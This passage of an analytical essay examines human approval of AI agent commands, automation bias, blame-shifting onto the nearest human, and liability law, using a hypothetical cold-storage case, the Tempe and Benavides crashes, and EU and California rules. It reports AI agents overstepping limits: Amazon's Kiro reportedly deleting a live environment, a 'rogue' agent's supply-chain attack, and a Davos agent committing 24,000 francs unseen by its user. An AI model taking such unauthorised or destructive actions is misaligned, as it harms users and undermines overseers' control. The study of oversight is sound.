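Relevant knowledge seems to matter more. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Beck and colleagues found that people caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. For the warehouse, this suggests choosing an approver who knows refrigeration over one who has used many agents.

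Programmers who noticed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. They presumably spent some of the extra time fixing the defect, so these figures don't show how much more time would improve detection. But a person with fifteen seconds can't run a test or phone a colleague. Feedback may help too. Participants fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions did, though practice could explain some of that gain. Most approvers of individual commands get little feedback, because a bad approval often has no visible result for hours.

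Making the approver care more is a less promising remedy. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was only £0.75, and people may already have been trying their best. The prospect of losing a job is a much stronger incentive, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability. Still, no incentive gives an engineer information about what "apply profile B" does. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors in the emissions task, but they also rejected more correct figures.

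A warning from someone else can also help an approver stop a dangerous action. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a human reviewer who refused a harmful change that an agent had proposed to a software project. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) adds that a student had helped by warning the reviewer. Few approvers have someone to warn them, but software can provide some of the same help. Li and colleagues found that warnings work best when they interrupt the task and are easy to check.

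All this favours asking people about a small number of consequential actions. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that checkpoints belong before changes that are serious or hard to reverse, when the agent is very uncertain, and when the action affects people other than the user. Their argument is conceptual, but the experiments suggest that the approver should also see the likely consequence, know enough to judge it, and have time to check it against something other than the agent's own account.

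In the cold-storage case, the company could let the maintenance agent do routine work within set limits without asking. Before stopping the compressors, the agent would have to interrupt a refrigeration engineer, list which halls would warm up and what was stored in them, and wait while the engineer checked. That engineer would be much more likely to save the goods than one who saw the same command as the sixtieth prompt of the session.

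## Why the nearest person is blamed

The engineer at the sixtieth prompt probably had little chance of catching the dangerous command, but people who hear about the spoiled goods may know only that somebody clicked yes. Research on real accidents and a series of experiments help explain when that is enough for people to blame the engineer.

### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish applied this idea to accidents with automated systems in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). In a moral crumple zone, a person who had limited control over the system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish thinks this can happen even if no one intends it.

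One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water in part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water couldn't get through because someone had left another valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that this second valve was closed. The operators also had to infer one of the water levels from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

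Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without the human failures. Elish agrees that the operators made things worse, but she objects that much of the coverage didn't look beyond them. The managers had kept the reactor running for weeks with a troublesome pipe and had told workers to cut corners on valve tests. The control room's designers had left out information the operators needed.

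Technical standards can have the same effect. Elish explains that US regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover itself causes an accident, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed. A developer could similarly defend an approval prompt by saying that it appeared on time, displayed the command and waited for an answer. In a medical example from *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a chatbot recommends a drug that is dangerous for the patient, and people blame the nurse who was supposed to catch the mistake.

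Elish chose accidents that illustrate the pattern, so they can't show how common it is. She studied how people, mainly in the United States, perceive blame, and did not examine legal liability. She also describes a case that turned out differently, in which a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s while indicating to the technician that it had delivered nothing. The *New York Times* blamed a "computer mistake". Elish notes that the public heard about these accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault.

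Anyone who uses the term also assumes they know who had control, so they must establish what was on the screen before applying it to the cold-storage engineer.

### Blame in a chain of events

Psychologists can change one detail of a story and see whether people assign blame differently. In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) asked people to rate the key events in sequences that ended badly. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports that those participants rated actions higher on both cause and blame when the actions were intentional or had foreseeable results. Research has also generally found that people see later events as more important causes than earlier ones. But in a 2014 study by Reuter and colleagues, this effect almost disappeared when the earlier person had broken a norm and the later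 one had not.

An approval comes late in the chain and is voluntary, so it is likely to attract blame even if the approver couldn't foresee the result. The 2014 finding suggests that people might blame the company instead of the engineer, but only if they learned that the company had set the agent's permissions carelessly.

Awad and Levine (2020), with six colleagues, tested how people divide blame between drivers and automated cars. Their data come from an earlier generation of automated cars, but their design is still useful. Participants read about a car with a main driver and a second driver who could override the first. Either driver could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In other stories both drivers made mistakes, with the main driver staying on course towards a pedestrian and the second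 driver failing to step in. For these stories, the 786 participants in the first experiment rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine for blame and causal responsibility on a 100-point scale.

The difference was about 11 points when participants read realistic newspaper articles, and under 3 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, so the bias against humans may be real but small. Being the last driver lowered a driver's rating by about 7 points in one experiment but made no clear difference in the representative sample. This counts against the idea that people simply blame whoever acted last.

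Adding a person reduced the blame on the machine. Participants rated the blame on a fully automated car, or the company behind it, at 75.6 after a fatal mistake. When the same car had a human backup driver who also failed to act, the rating fell to 59.5. If approval steps work the same way, a developer could gain some protection from blame just by adding a human approver.

People may even blame someone who had no real chance to act. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people blame a human more if the machine had a manual mode, even when the human lacked the time or ability to use it. Dinerstein (2024), in *The Illusion of Control*, describes one experiment in which 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that swerved into another car. The half who learned that the car had a manual mode, and that the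 owner had chosen not to use it, condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable. The manual mode shifted only part of the responsibility, since both groups still considered the manufacturer more liable than the owner.

### Newer experiments with AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. An investigation had found the team at fault for a mistake, but the story didn't say which member had caused it. In one version, where the mistake was only a set of wrong file numbers, participants put an employee's share of responsibility at 65 out of 100 if the other member was an AI, and at 54 if it was another employee.

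When participants imagined being on a team that had discriminated against applicants, they also rated their own responsibility higher with an AI partner (48) than with a human one (41). Nyilasy and colleagues attribute part of this difference to participants' belief that the AI had less freedom to choose what it did, which accounted for a little under half of the effect in their analysis. They did not register the studies in advance, and the deliberately vague story gave participants little to judge by except who was human.

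Carro and Lagnado gave people more detail and sometimes got the opposite result. In their stories, someone steals money by hacking into bank accounts. The researchers varied whether a person or an AI gave the instruction, and whether the instruction included the hacking. Participants rated how much blame each deserved, from 0 to 100.

| Story | Blame on the human | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
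| Human tells AI to hack accounts, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| Human tells AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI tells human to hack accounts, and the human does | 87 | 57 |
| AI tells human to make money, and the human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

Participants blamed the AI more than the user when the AI chose the harmful method itself. But they were harsher on a human who made the same choice, giving the human 94 and the AI 74. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped safety tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the theft, although it was far from the final act, and they judged the user less harshly than when the story left the developer out.

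Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, also found no general bias against humans. In three studies with 628 people, a human and a machine acted independently. Participants put more blame on whichever had broken a rule, whether human or machine.

None of these experiments tested a person who approved an agent's command. In the cold-storage case, the agent chose the method, as in the second story in the table, but the engineer then approved it. People who see that approval as adopting the agent's plan might judge the engineer almost as harshly as a user who had asked for the compressors to stop. If they learn that the prompt hid the consequence, their rating may be closer to the 50 that participants gave the user who had only asked for money.

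The person in the loop may feel less responsible than outsiders think they are. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. A support system offered them six, four, two or one of the possible actions, depending on their group, and everyone could also reject all of them. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People offered one action felt less responsible than the others, but two were enough to remove the difference. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. An engineer who can only accept or refuse a command may likewise feel they had no real choice, while outsiders blame them because they could have refused.

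### The Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Television stations repeatedly played police video that showed the operator looking down shortly before the impact. Elish reports that Tempe's police chief soon told a journalist that Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the operator.

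In a preliminary report two months later, the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, said the car's software had failed to identify the pedestrian correctly. Uber's system had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which might have stopped the car in time.

In its final report, in November 2019, the agency gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, and its failure to guard against the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The agency's chairman called the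 collision the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first.

Only the operator faced criminal charges. A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability in 2019. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber paid a settlement to members of the victim's family soon after the crash. But unlike the Florida jury in the Tesla case, which divided fault by percentage, a criminal court does not divide guilt that way.

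The case only partly fits Elish's idea. Investigators found serious faults at the company, and the state prosecuted the person with the least power to correct them. But the operator had some control over the outcome. Although the car's warning came too late to help, she could have watched the road without it.

### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, stopped working. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers had been using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes. According to four people familiar with the matter, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that the outage mainly affected China. It also reports that Amazon's leaders had set a target of 80% weekly use of Kiro and were tracking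 how many employees used it.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and "not AI". It said the interruption had affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. It also denied the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment.

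It seems nobody gave final approval. An Amazon employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". The "user" in Amazon's explanation was therefore someone working near the agent who had not signed off on the deletion.

Amazon's own account also places the mistake before the agent acted. The engineer used a role that allowed too much, but someone must have decided what that role allowed, and Amazon did not say who. "User error" is a fair description if the engineer set up the role, but if another team did, Amazon is blaming the engineer for a setting they may not have known about. The cold-storage company could do the same by calling the loss an approval error and not saying who gave the agent access to the compressors.

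Amazon argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. That is a good reason to restrict permissions, but it doesn't show that the AI played no part. If the newspaper's sources are right, the outage required both the excessive permissions and the agent's decision to delete the environment, so both meet the but-for test. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* argues that the engineers had authorised Kiro to help with coding, but nobody had authorised it to judge that deletion was the right fix. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers shouldn't have that much access to live systems without peer review, whether or not they use AI.

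Amazon then required peer review for access to production systems. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't explain who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

In March 2026, Amazon's retail business called a large group of engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. A briefing note seen by the *Financial Times* mentioned changes made with generative AI and said that safeguards for some new uses were "not yet fully established". Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported that senior engineers would have to approve such changes. Whether this prevents outages will depend on what the engineers can see and how much they have to review. If such a change causes another outage, a named person will have approved it, which was apparently not the case in December.

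### Workers who answer for AI decisions

Many people have to answer for AI decisions they never approved. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management at their workplaces, for about 90 minutes each. They asked the workers to demonstrate the AI systems they used and describe how decisions were made between worker and AI. They then compared who issued each decision, who could challenge it, and who had to explain it to others.

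The six healthcare workers, all doctors, treated AI as an assistant and kept the final decision. They had authority and accountability, but some wanted the software to warn them when its output might be unreliable. One radiologist wanted a warning if a scan didn't resemble the system's training data.

The five finance workers were in a weaker position. An automated system approved or refused loans, and the workers had to explain the result to the customer. Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record". One banker said that customers don't ask the system why it refused them, because "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer". A loan officer described two people in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. He could only tell the customer that he didn't know why and was sorry.

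Some of these workers thought they could see what the system had missed. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. The managers' experience suggested that the refusals didn't reflect these customers' real circumstances, but they had little opportunity to add that information or change the result. Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority has moved to the AI.

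The study is small. It examined each of the AI's roles mostly in one industry, so its results can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of working in a bank or a hospital. The researchers didn't interview customers or the managers who had chosen the systems. Having to explain a refusal is different from losing a job over it, and the interviews don't establish how often employers punish workers for an AI's mistakes.

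A longer field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology provides some similar evidence. Anne-Sophie Mayer and two colleagues described it in *Harvard Business Review* in July 2026. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports their finding that employers expected workers to justify AI decisions they had not made. When workers couldn't keep learning from the people they explained decisions to, this duty tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer.

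The five management workers in Lee and colleagues' study described a similar pressure. Their systems assigned shifts or made recommendations that people normally followed. A recruiting director said that once the AI had made a recommendation, choosing anything else "feels like the decision that needs defending". An approver can face the same pressure. The cold-storage engineer may have to explain the delay that evening if they refuse a command, but will probably have to explain an approval only if something goes wrong, and most commands are safe.

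## How courts and statutes treat the human supervisor

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal Autopilot crash. The driver was supposed to be supervising the car, and nobody doubted that he had been careless. The dispute was over whether Tesla was still liable.

### The crash in Key Largo

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was keeping the car in its lane and controlling its speed, which it limited to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously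 injured.

Before the trial, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) set out the undisputed facts. The car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no warning and did not brake. If McGee had been looking, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about eleven seconds at his speed. He knew stopping at signs was his job, and he said nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. Both sides agreed that in the last five seconds he had been better placed than Tesla to avoid it.

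McGee's last chance to prevent the crash did not settle the case by itself, and Tesla had had earlier chances. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts", the system's penalty for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed Autopilot. On the final trip, he had one strikeout and five audible warnings before the crash. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. Its manual said the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let drivers use it on roads like this one.

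### The arguments about the driver

After the trial, Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash. He had been speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla said that no car in the world in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the pedal. The plaintiffs' own experts partly supported this argument by conceding that drivers without Autopilot also get distracted by phones, that other drivers had run the same stop sign, and that disabling Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. If he would have done the same thing in an ordinary car, Autopilot's design was not a but-for cause of the crash.

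The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design had encouraged McGee's inattention. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, they criticised the name "Autopilot", the failure to confine the system to suitable roads, and its weak checks on driver attention. They also said the car should have braked for an obstacle outside its lane. McGee had believed that Autopilot would stop for a parked car. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, thought he had reached for the phone because he expected the car to make up for his inattention. She had no study showing that the name confused drivers, and she accepted that he might have been distracted anyway.

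The strikeouts seem better evidence than anyone's reconstruction of what McGee was thinking. They showed Tesla that McGee kept looking away and that its penalty did not stop him. Cummings thought a remedy Tesla introduced in a later recall would probably have suspended McGee from Autopilot on the day of the crash. He could still have dropped his phone while driving manually, but he would have had less reason to think the car would manage without him.

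### From percentages to dollars

The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, a law firm's analysis, reports that the jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million and those of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million. Tesla owed only its 33% share of that $129 million.

| | Jury's figure | Owed by Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the parents | $59 million | $19.47 million |
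| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

McGee's share came to $86.43 million. He had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant at the trial, but the jury could still assign him a percentage of the fault, and Tesla did not have to pay his share. Defence lawyers call this the "empty chair" and like it because someone who is not a party has no lawyer there to argue for a smaller share. In the cold-storage case, the customer might settle with the warehouse company and then sue the developer. In a state with Florida's rules, the developer could then blame the engineer at trial, even if nobody had sued the engineer.

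McGee's 67% share of the fault did not reduce the punitive damages, because they punished Tesla for its own conduct. To award them, the jury had to find clear and convincing evidence that Tesla was guilty of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, meaning something close to conscious disregard for other people's safety. Without the punitive damages, Tesla would have owed less than a fifth as much.

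### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. According to Insurance Journal (2026), she wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending.

Several groups filed briefs on Tesla's side in July 2026. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber wrote with three other business associations, argues that a manufacturer does not have to make its product foolproof. Florida law judges a design by what was technically possible when the manufacturer made the product, and the associations say that the features the plaintiffs wanted were not standard in 2019. They add that those features had drawbacks, because a car that brakes for objects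 outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it.

An agent developer could make the same argument about automated checks, which sometimes block harmless commands. It would have more trouble with the argument from timing if it released an agent in late 2026 with only approval prompts, because competing products already check commands automatically.

Much of the appeal concerns the $200 million in punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible, and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. The first point is true but does not prove the second, because a company can be grossly negligent about a danger that someone else then makes worse. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot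 crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages.

The driver's percentage could change that limit substantially. Tesla argues that the court should triple only the compensation left after subtracting McGee's share, which is $42.57 million. That would set the limit at $127.71 million and save Tesla about $72 million. Tripling the full $129 million would set the limit at $387 million, too high to affect the award. On Tesla's reading, a supervisor's share of the blame therefore reduces both the compensation the company owes and the maximum punitive damages.

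### If the driver had sued

Suppose McGee had been the one badly hurt, with losses of $10 million, and a jury had divided the fault in the same way. Under pure comparative fault he would recover $3.3 million. Under a modified rule he would recover nothing, because his 67% share of the fault is over either cut-off. In 2023 Florida moved from the pure rule to a modified one for most negligence claims.

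Marquette University Law School points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver with 67% of the fault would collect nothing. *Benavides* was unusual because the victims were bystanders. The same finding that a design was defective can thus cost the manufacturer $42.57 million or nothing at all, depending on who was standing in the way. (Another jury might be gentler with a driver who was dead or paralysed, so the percentages might not stay the same.)

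A company that deploys an agent and loses its own goods is like the driver, while the customer of a cold-storage company is more like the couple beside the Tahoe.

### Driving compared with approving

McGee's 67% share of the blame is a poor guide to how much an approver should bear. McGee could see the road for himself, while an approver may see only what the agent's software displays. Any licensed driver understands a stop sign, but it takes a specialist to understand a command that raises a pressure cut-out. McGee also created some of the danger himself by speeding, whereas an engineer who only answers prompts has not overridden any safety feature.

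Some differences count against the approver. An engineer can often take another minute to decide, which a driver cannot do. A jury might also find a mistaken approval harder to forgive than McGee's lapse of attention, which lasted seconds, because approving is a deliberate act even if the person barely thinks about it.

The jury also had no employer to consider. McGee bought the car, chose the road and decided when to switch Autopilot on. At the warehouse, the company makes the equivalent choices, and the engineer works within them. A jury that started from *Benavides* would have to divide McGee's 67% between the engineer and the company.

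The evidence about strikeouts carries over more easily to AI approvals, because approval software can log how quickly each person answers and how often they refuse. If a company's logs show an engineer approving forty prompts in a row, each within two seconds, the company has a warning like the one Tesla had about McGee, and a plaintiff's lawyer will ask how it responded.

### California's AB 316

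California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They cannot use the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence, according to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026). A developer could not answer the cold-storage customer's claim by saying that the agent had decided to stop the compressors on its own.

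The statute does not create liability or remove the defendant's other defences. It expressly allows evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the comparative fault of any other person or organisation. A developer can therefore still argue that the engineer who approved the command was careless, and has more reason to do so because it cannot blame the machine.

In California, this argument would mostly affect how the defendants divide the damages among themselves. The state keeps joint and several liability for economic losses such as spoiled goods, so the customer could still collect the full $1,000,000 from any defendant found liable.

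The outcome is less clear when a developer says that nobody could have predicted what its agent did. This sounds like the forbidden defence, but it is also evidence about foreseeability, which the statute allows. Yao notes that developers cannot predict which particular mistake a model will make, and reports other scholars' reply that foreseeing mistakes of that general kind is enough. The reply is persuasive in the cold-storage case. A developer may not foresee the specific command, but it can foresee that an agent with access to industrial equipment will sometimes switch off the wrong thing. As Yao says, though, that only shows that the developer had to take care, and it does not help a court divide the fault.

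### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union treats the careless bystander differently than Florida does. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. Like American products liability, it does not require proof that the manufacturer was careless.

Under Article 13, if a defect and a third party's act together cause damage, the manufacturer still owes the injured person full compensation. It can try to recover some of the money from the third party under national law. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person, or someone for whom they are responsible, was also at fault.

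Suppose that an agent's defective design and an engineer's careless approval together cause an ammonia leak, which injures a neighbour. The engineer is a third party, so the neighbour can claim the whole loss from the developer. If the leak injures the engineer instead, the developer can ask the court to reduce the award because of the careless approval. If Article 13 had applied in *Benavides*, Tesla would have owed the victims the full $129 million in compensation and would have had to pursue McGee for his share.

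The directive would not help the cold-storage customer. Only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes damage to property used solely for professional purposes, such as a food company's stock. It also would not make the warehouse company liable for using the agent unless the company had substantially modified the agent. The customer would have to rely on national negligence and contract law.

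### Oversight duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties on companies before any harm occurs. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, usually the developers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

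Together the two articles cover most of what practical control requires, but they are vaguer about time. Neither limits how many decisions one person may face in a shift or sets a minimum time for each, so a deployer could staff the role with qualified people and still overwhelm them. A regulator might treat an impossible workload as a failure of support, but the text leaves this open.

These duties fall on companies, which can be fined for breaching them. The Act does not make an employee who oversees a system liable when oversight fails, nor does it give injured people a claim for damages. But a breach of the Act can help an injured person claim under the Product Liability Directive, which requires courts to presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If a high-risk system's screen made effective oversight impossible,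 the injured person could argue that this breach of Article 14 triggers the presumption. The developer would then have to rebut the presumption, and could not reduce its liability to a bystander by blaming the overseer.

Both articles were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

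The category of high-risk systems is also narrower than it sounds. It includes software that assesses whether a person should get a loan, so its rules could help bank workers who have to explain decisions they cannot change. It also covers safety components in electricity and water supply, but probably not a maintenance agent at a food warehouse or an ordinary coding agent.

### How contracts move the loss

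Business customers usually accept the developer's standard terms, which can override much of what liability law would otherwise decide. These terms commonly make the customer responsible for checking the AI's output and cap the developer's liability, often at the fees paid over the previous year.

Suppose the warehouse company pays $30,000 a year for its agent and loses $1,000,000 of its own goods. If the developer is 20% at fault, the company could recover $200,000 under pure comparative fault. The cap would cut that to $30,000.

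The cap does not bind a customer of the warehouse who never signed the developer's terms. But developers can ask for an indemnity, a promise by the deployer to reimburse them for claims by outsiders. If the customer sued the developer and won $200,000, the warehouse company would have to reimburse the developer, who would then have paid nothing for its poorly designed prompt. Courts refuse to enforce some of these clauses, for instance where the developer was grossly negligent. The Product Liability Directive also stops a manufacturer from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, but it leaves businesses largely free to move the cost between themselves afterwards.

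A large deployer can bargain for better terms, but a small warehouse company probably has to accept what it is offered, even though such companies are the least able to judge how often an approver will miss a dangerous command.

### What courts have yet to decide

No court seems to have divided a loss yet between a company that deployed an AI agent and a person who approved the agent's action. The closest incident that Yao discusses is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research, and a colleague had signed the brief without checking the cases. The judge found that the lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers and imposed a single $5,000 penalty on both of them and their firm.

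The signature in *Mata* was effectively an approval. But the judge was punishing misconduct in court and had no reason to divide the penalty or to consider ChatGPT's developer. The lawyers had also kept defending the citations after others questioned them, and they could have looked up each case in minutes. An engineer asked to approve an obscure command usually has no comparable reference to check.

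Future disputes may look more like another of Yao's examples. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported on a man who had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the agent to arrange access but never saw the sponsorship before the agent agreed to it.

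### Proposals for dividing responsibility

Yao proposes that courts first identify the type of interaction between the person and the AI, then use the agent's log to find where events departed from what the person had authorised. Each type of interaction corresponds to existing law.

| Type of interaction | Example | Existing law that Yao would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Person controls each step | Using a text editor | Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings |
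| Person sets the goal, agent chooses the steps | The Davos sponsorship | The test for independent contractors, which asks who controlled how the work was done |
| AI recommends, person carries it out | The invented court cases | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation |
| Agent changes course without checking with anyone | A companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm | Strict product liability, and the rule that employers do not answer for an employee's private detours |

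The types fit agents well because a single incident can pass through several of them. For example, the warehouse's maintenance session might begin with a person setting the goal and end with the agent following a course nobody had chosen.

This scheme runs into difficulty at the approval prompt. For the Davos agent, Yao asks whether the sponsorship was part of a plan the user shared or a route the agent chose and never presented to him. If he had woken up and tapped "yes" on a request to "finalise event arrangements", the log would show that the agent had asked, but he still would not have known about the 24,000 francs. A court that relied on the log could mistake the cold-storage engineer's click on a cryptic service name for agreement to stop the compressors. Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers, under which an agent should check its limits, be open about what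 it does not know, confirm its course while running and keep proper records. That standard would reduce the danger if courts asked what information the prompt had given the person.

Under a negligence standard for the capacity to oversee, a court would ask whether the deployer had given the approver enough information, time, training and authority to catch the kind of mistake that occurred. If it had not, the deployer would be negligent even if the approver had acted reasonably, which would fill a gap left by vicarious liability. The standard needs no new legislation, and a court could start from the list in Article 26. The risk is that companies would respond with easily produced paperwork, such as a training certificate and a job description that mentions authority. Experiments have found that even well-informed reviewers approve many unsafe requests, so the court would have to look at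 what approvers in that job actually caught.

The legal scholar Charlotte Tschider goes further in *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024). She argues that liability should shift from the person in the loop to the people outside it who choose an AI product's data and design and who train, test and tune it. She thinks negligence and product liability law often fail to reach them, partly because contracts separate the companies that create AI products from the harm those products do. Her argument fits the case of the engineer who saw only a cryptic name, since the people who designed the prompt had far more control over what it displayed.

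It fits less well if an engineer reads "stop all compressors", has ten minutes to think, and approves it anyway. Tschider's emphasis on development could also leave out the warehouse manager who gave the agent access to the refrigeration. That manager was outside the loop too, but worked for the deployer and had no part in designing the AI. A court using the capacity standard would examine the manager's decision directly, while one using Yao's scheme would reach it by asking what the company had authorised the agent to do.

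## Whether the approver should be held responsible

A court that examines the manager's decision about permissions still has to decide what to make of the engineer's click. The case against blaming approvers rests on five premises:

1. Approving an agent's action makes someone the last person able to stop it.
2. People tend to blame that person if the action does harm.
3. That person often could not have spotted the danger.
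4. Someone who acted earlier could often have prevented the harm more cheaply.
5. Responsibility should go to the people best able to prevent harm.

If all five claims are true, final sign-off often puts the blame on the wrong person. Accident histories support the claim about blame, though some experiments found little bias. Approvers' low detection rates support the claim about spotting danger, and the modest burden of a permission limit supports the claim about less burdensome precautions. No experiment can settle who should be held responsible, because that is a value judgement.

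The word "often" leaves a gap in the argument. Suppose the danger was impossible to spot in 60% of harmful approvals, and someone earlier could have taken an easier precaution in 60% of them. Both might be true in as few as 20% of harmful approvals. The overlap is probably much larger in practice, because it is usually easy for a developer to fix a prompt that hides a danger.

### The last person able to act

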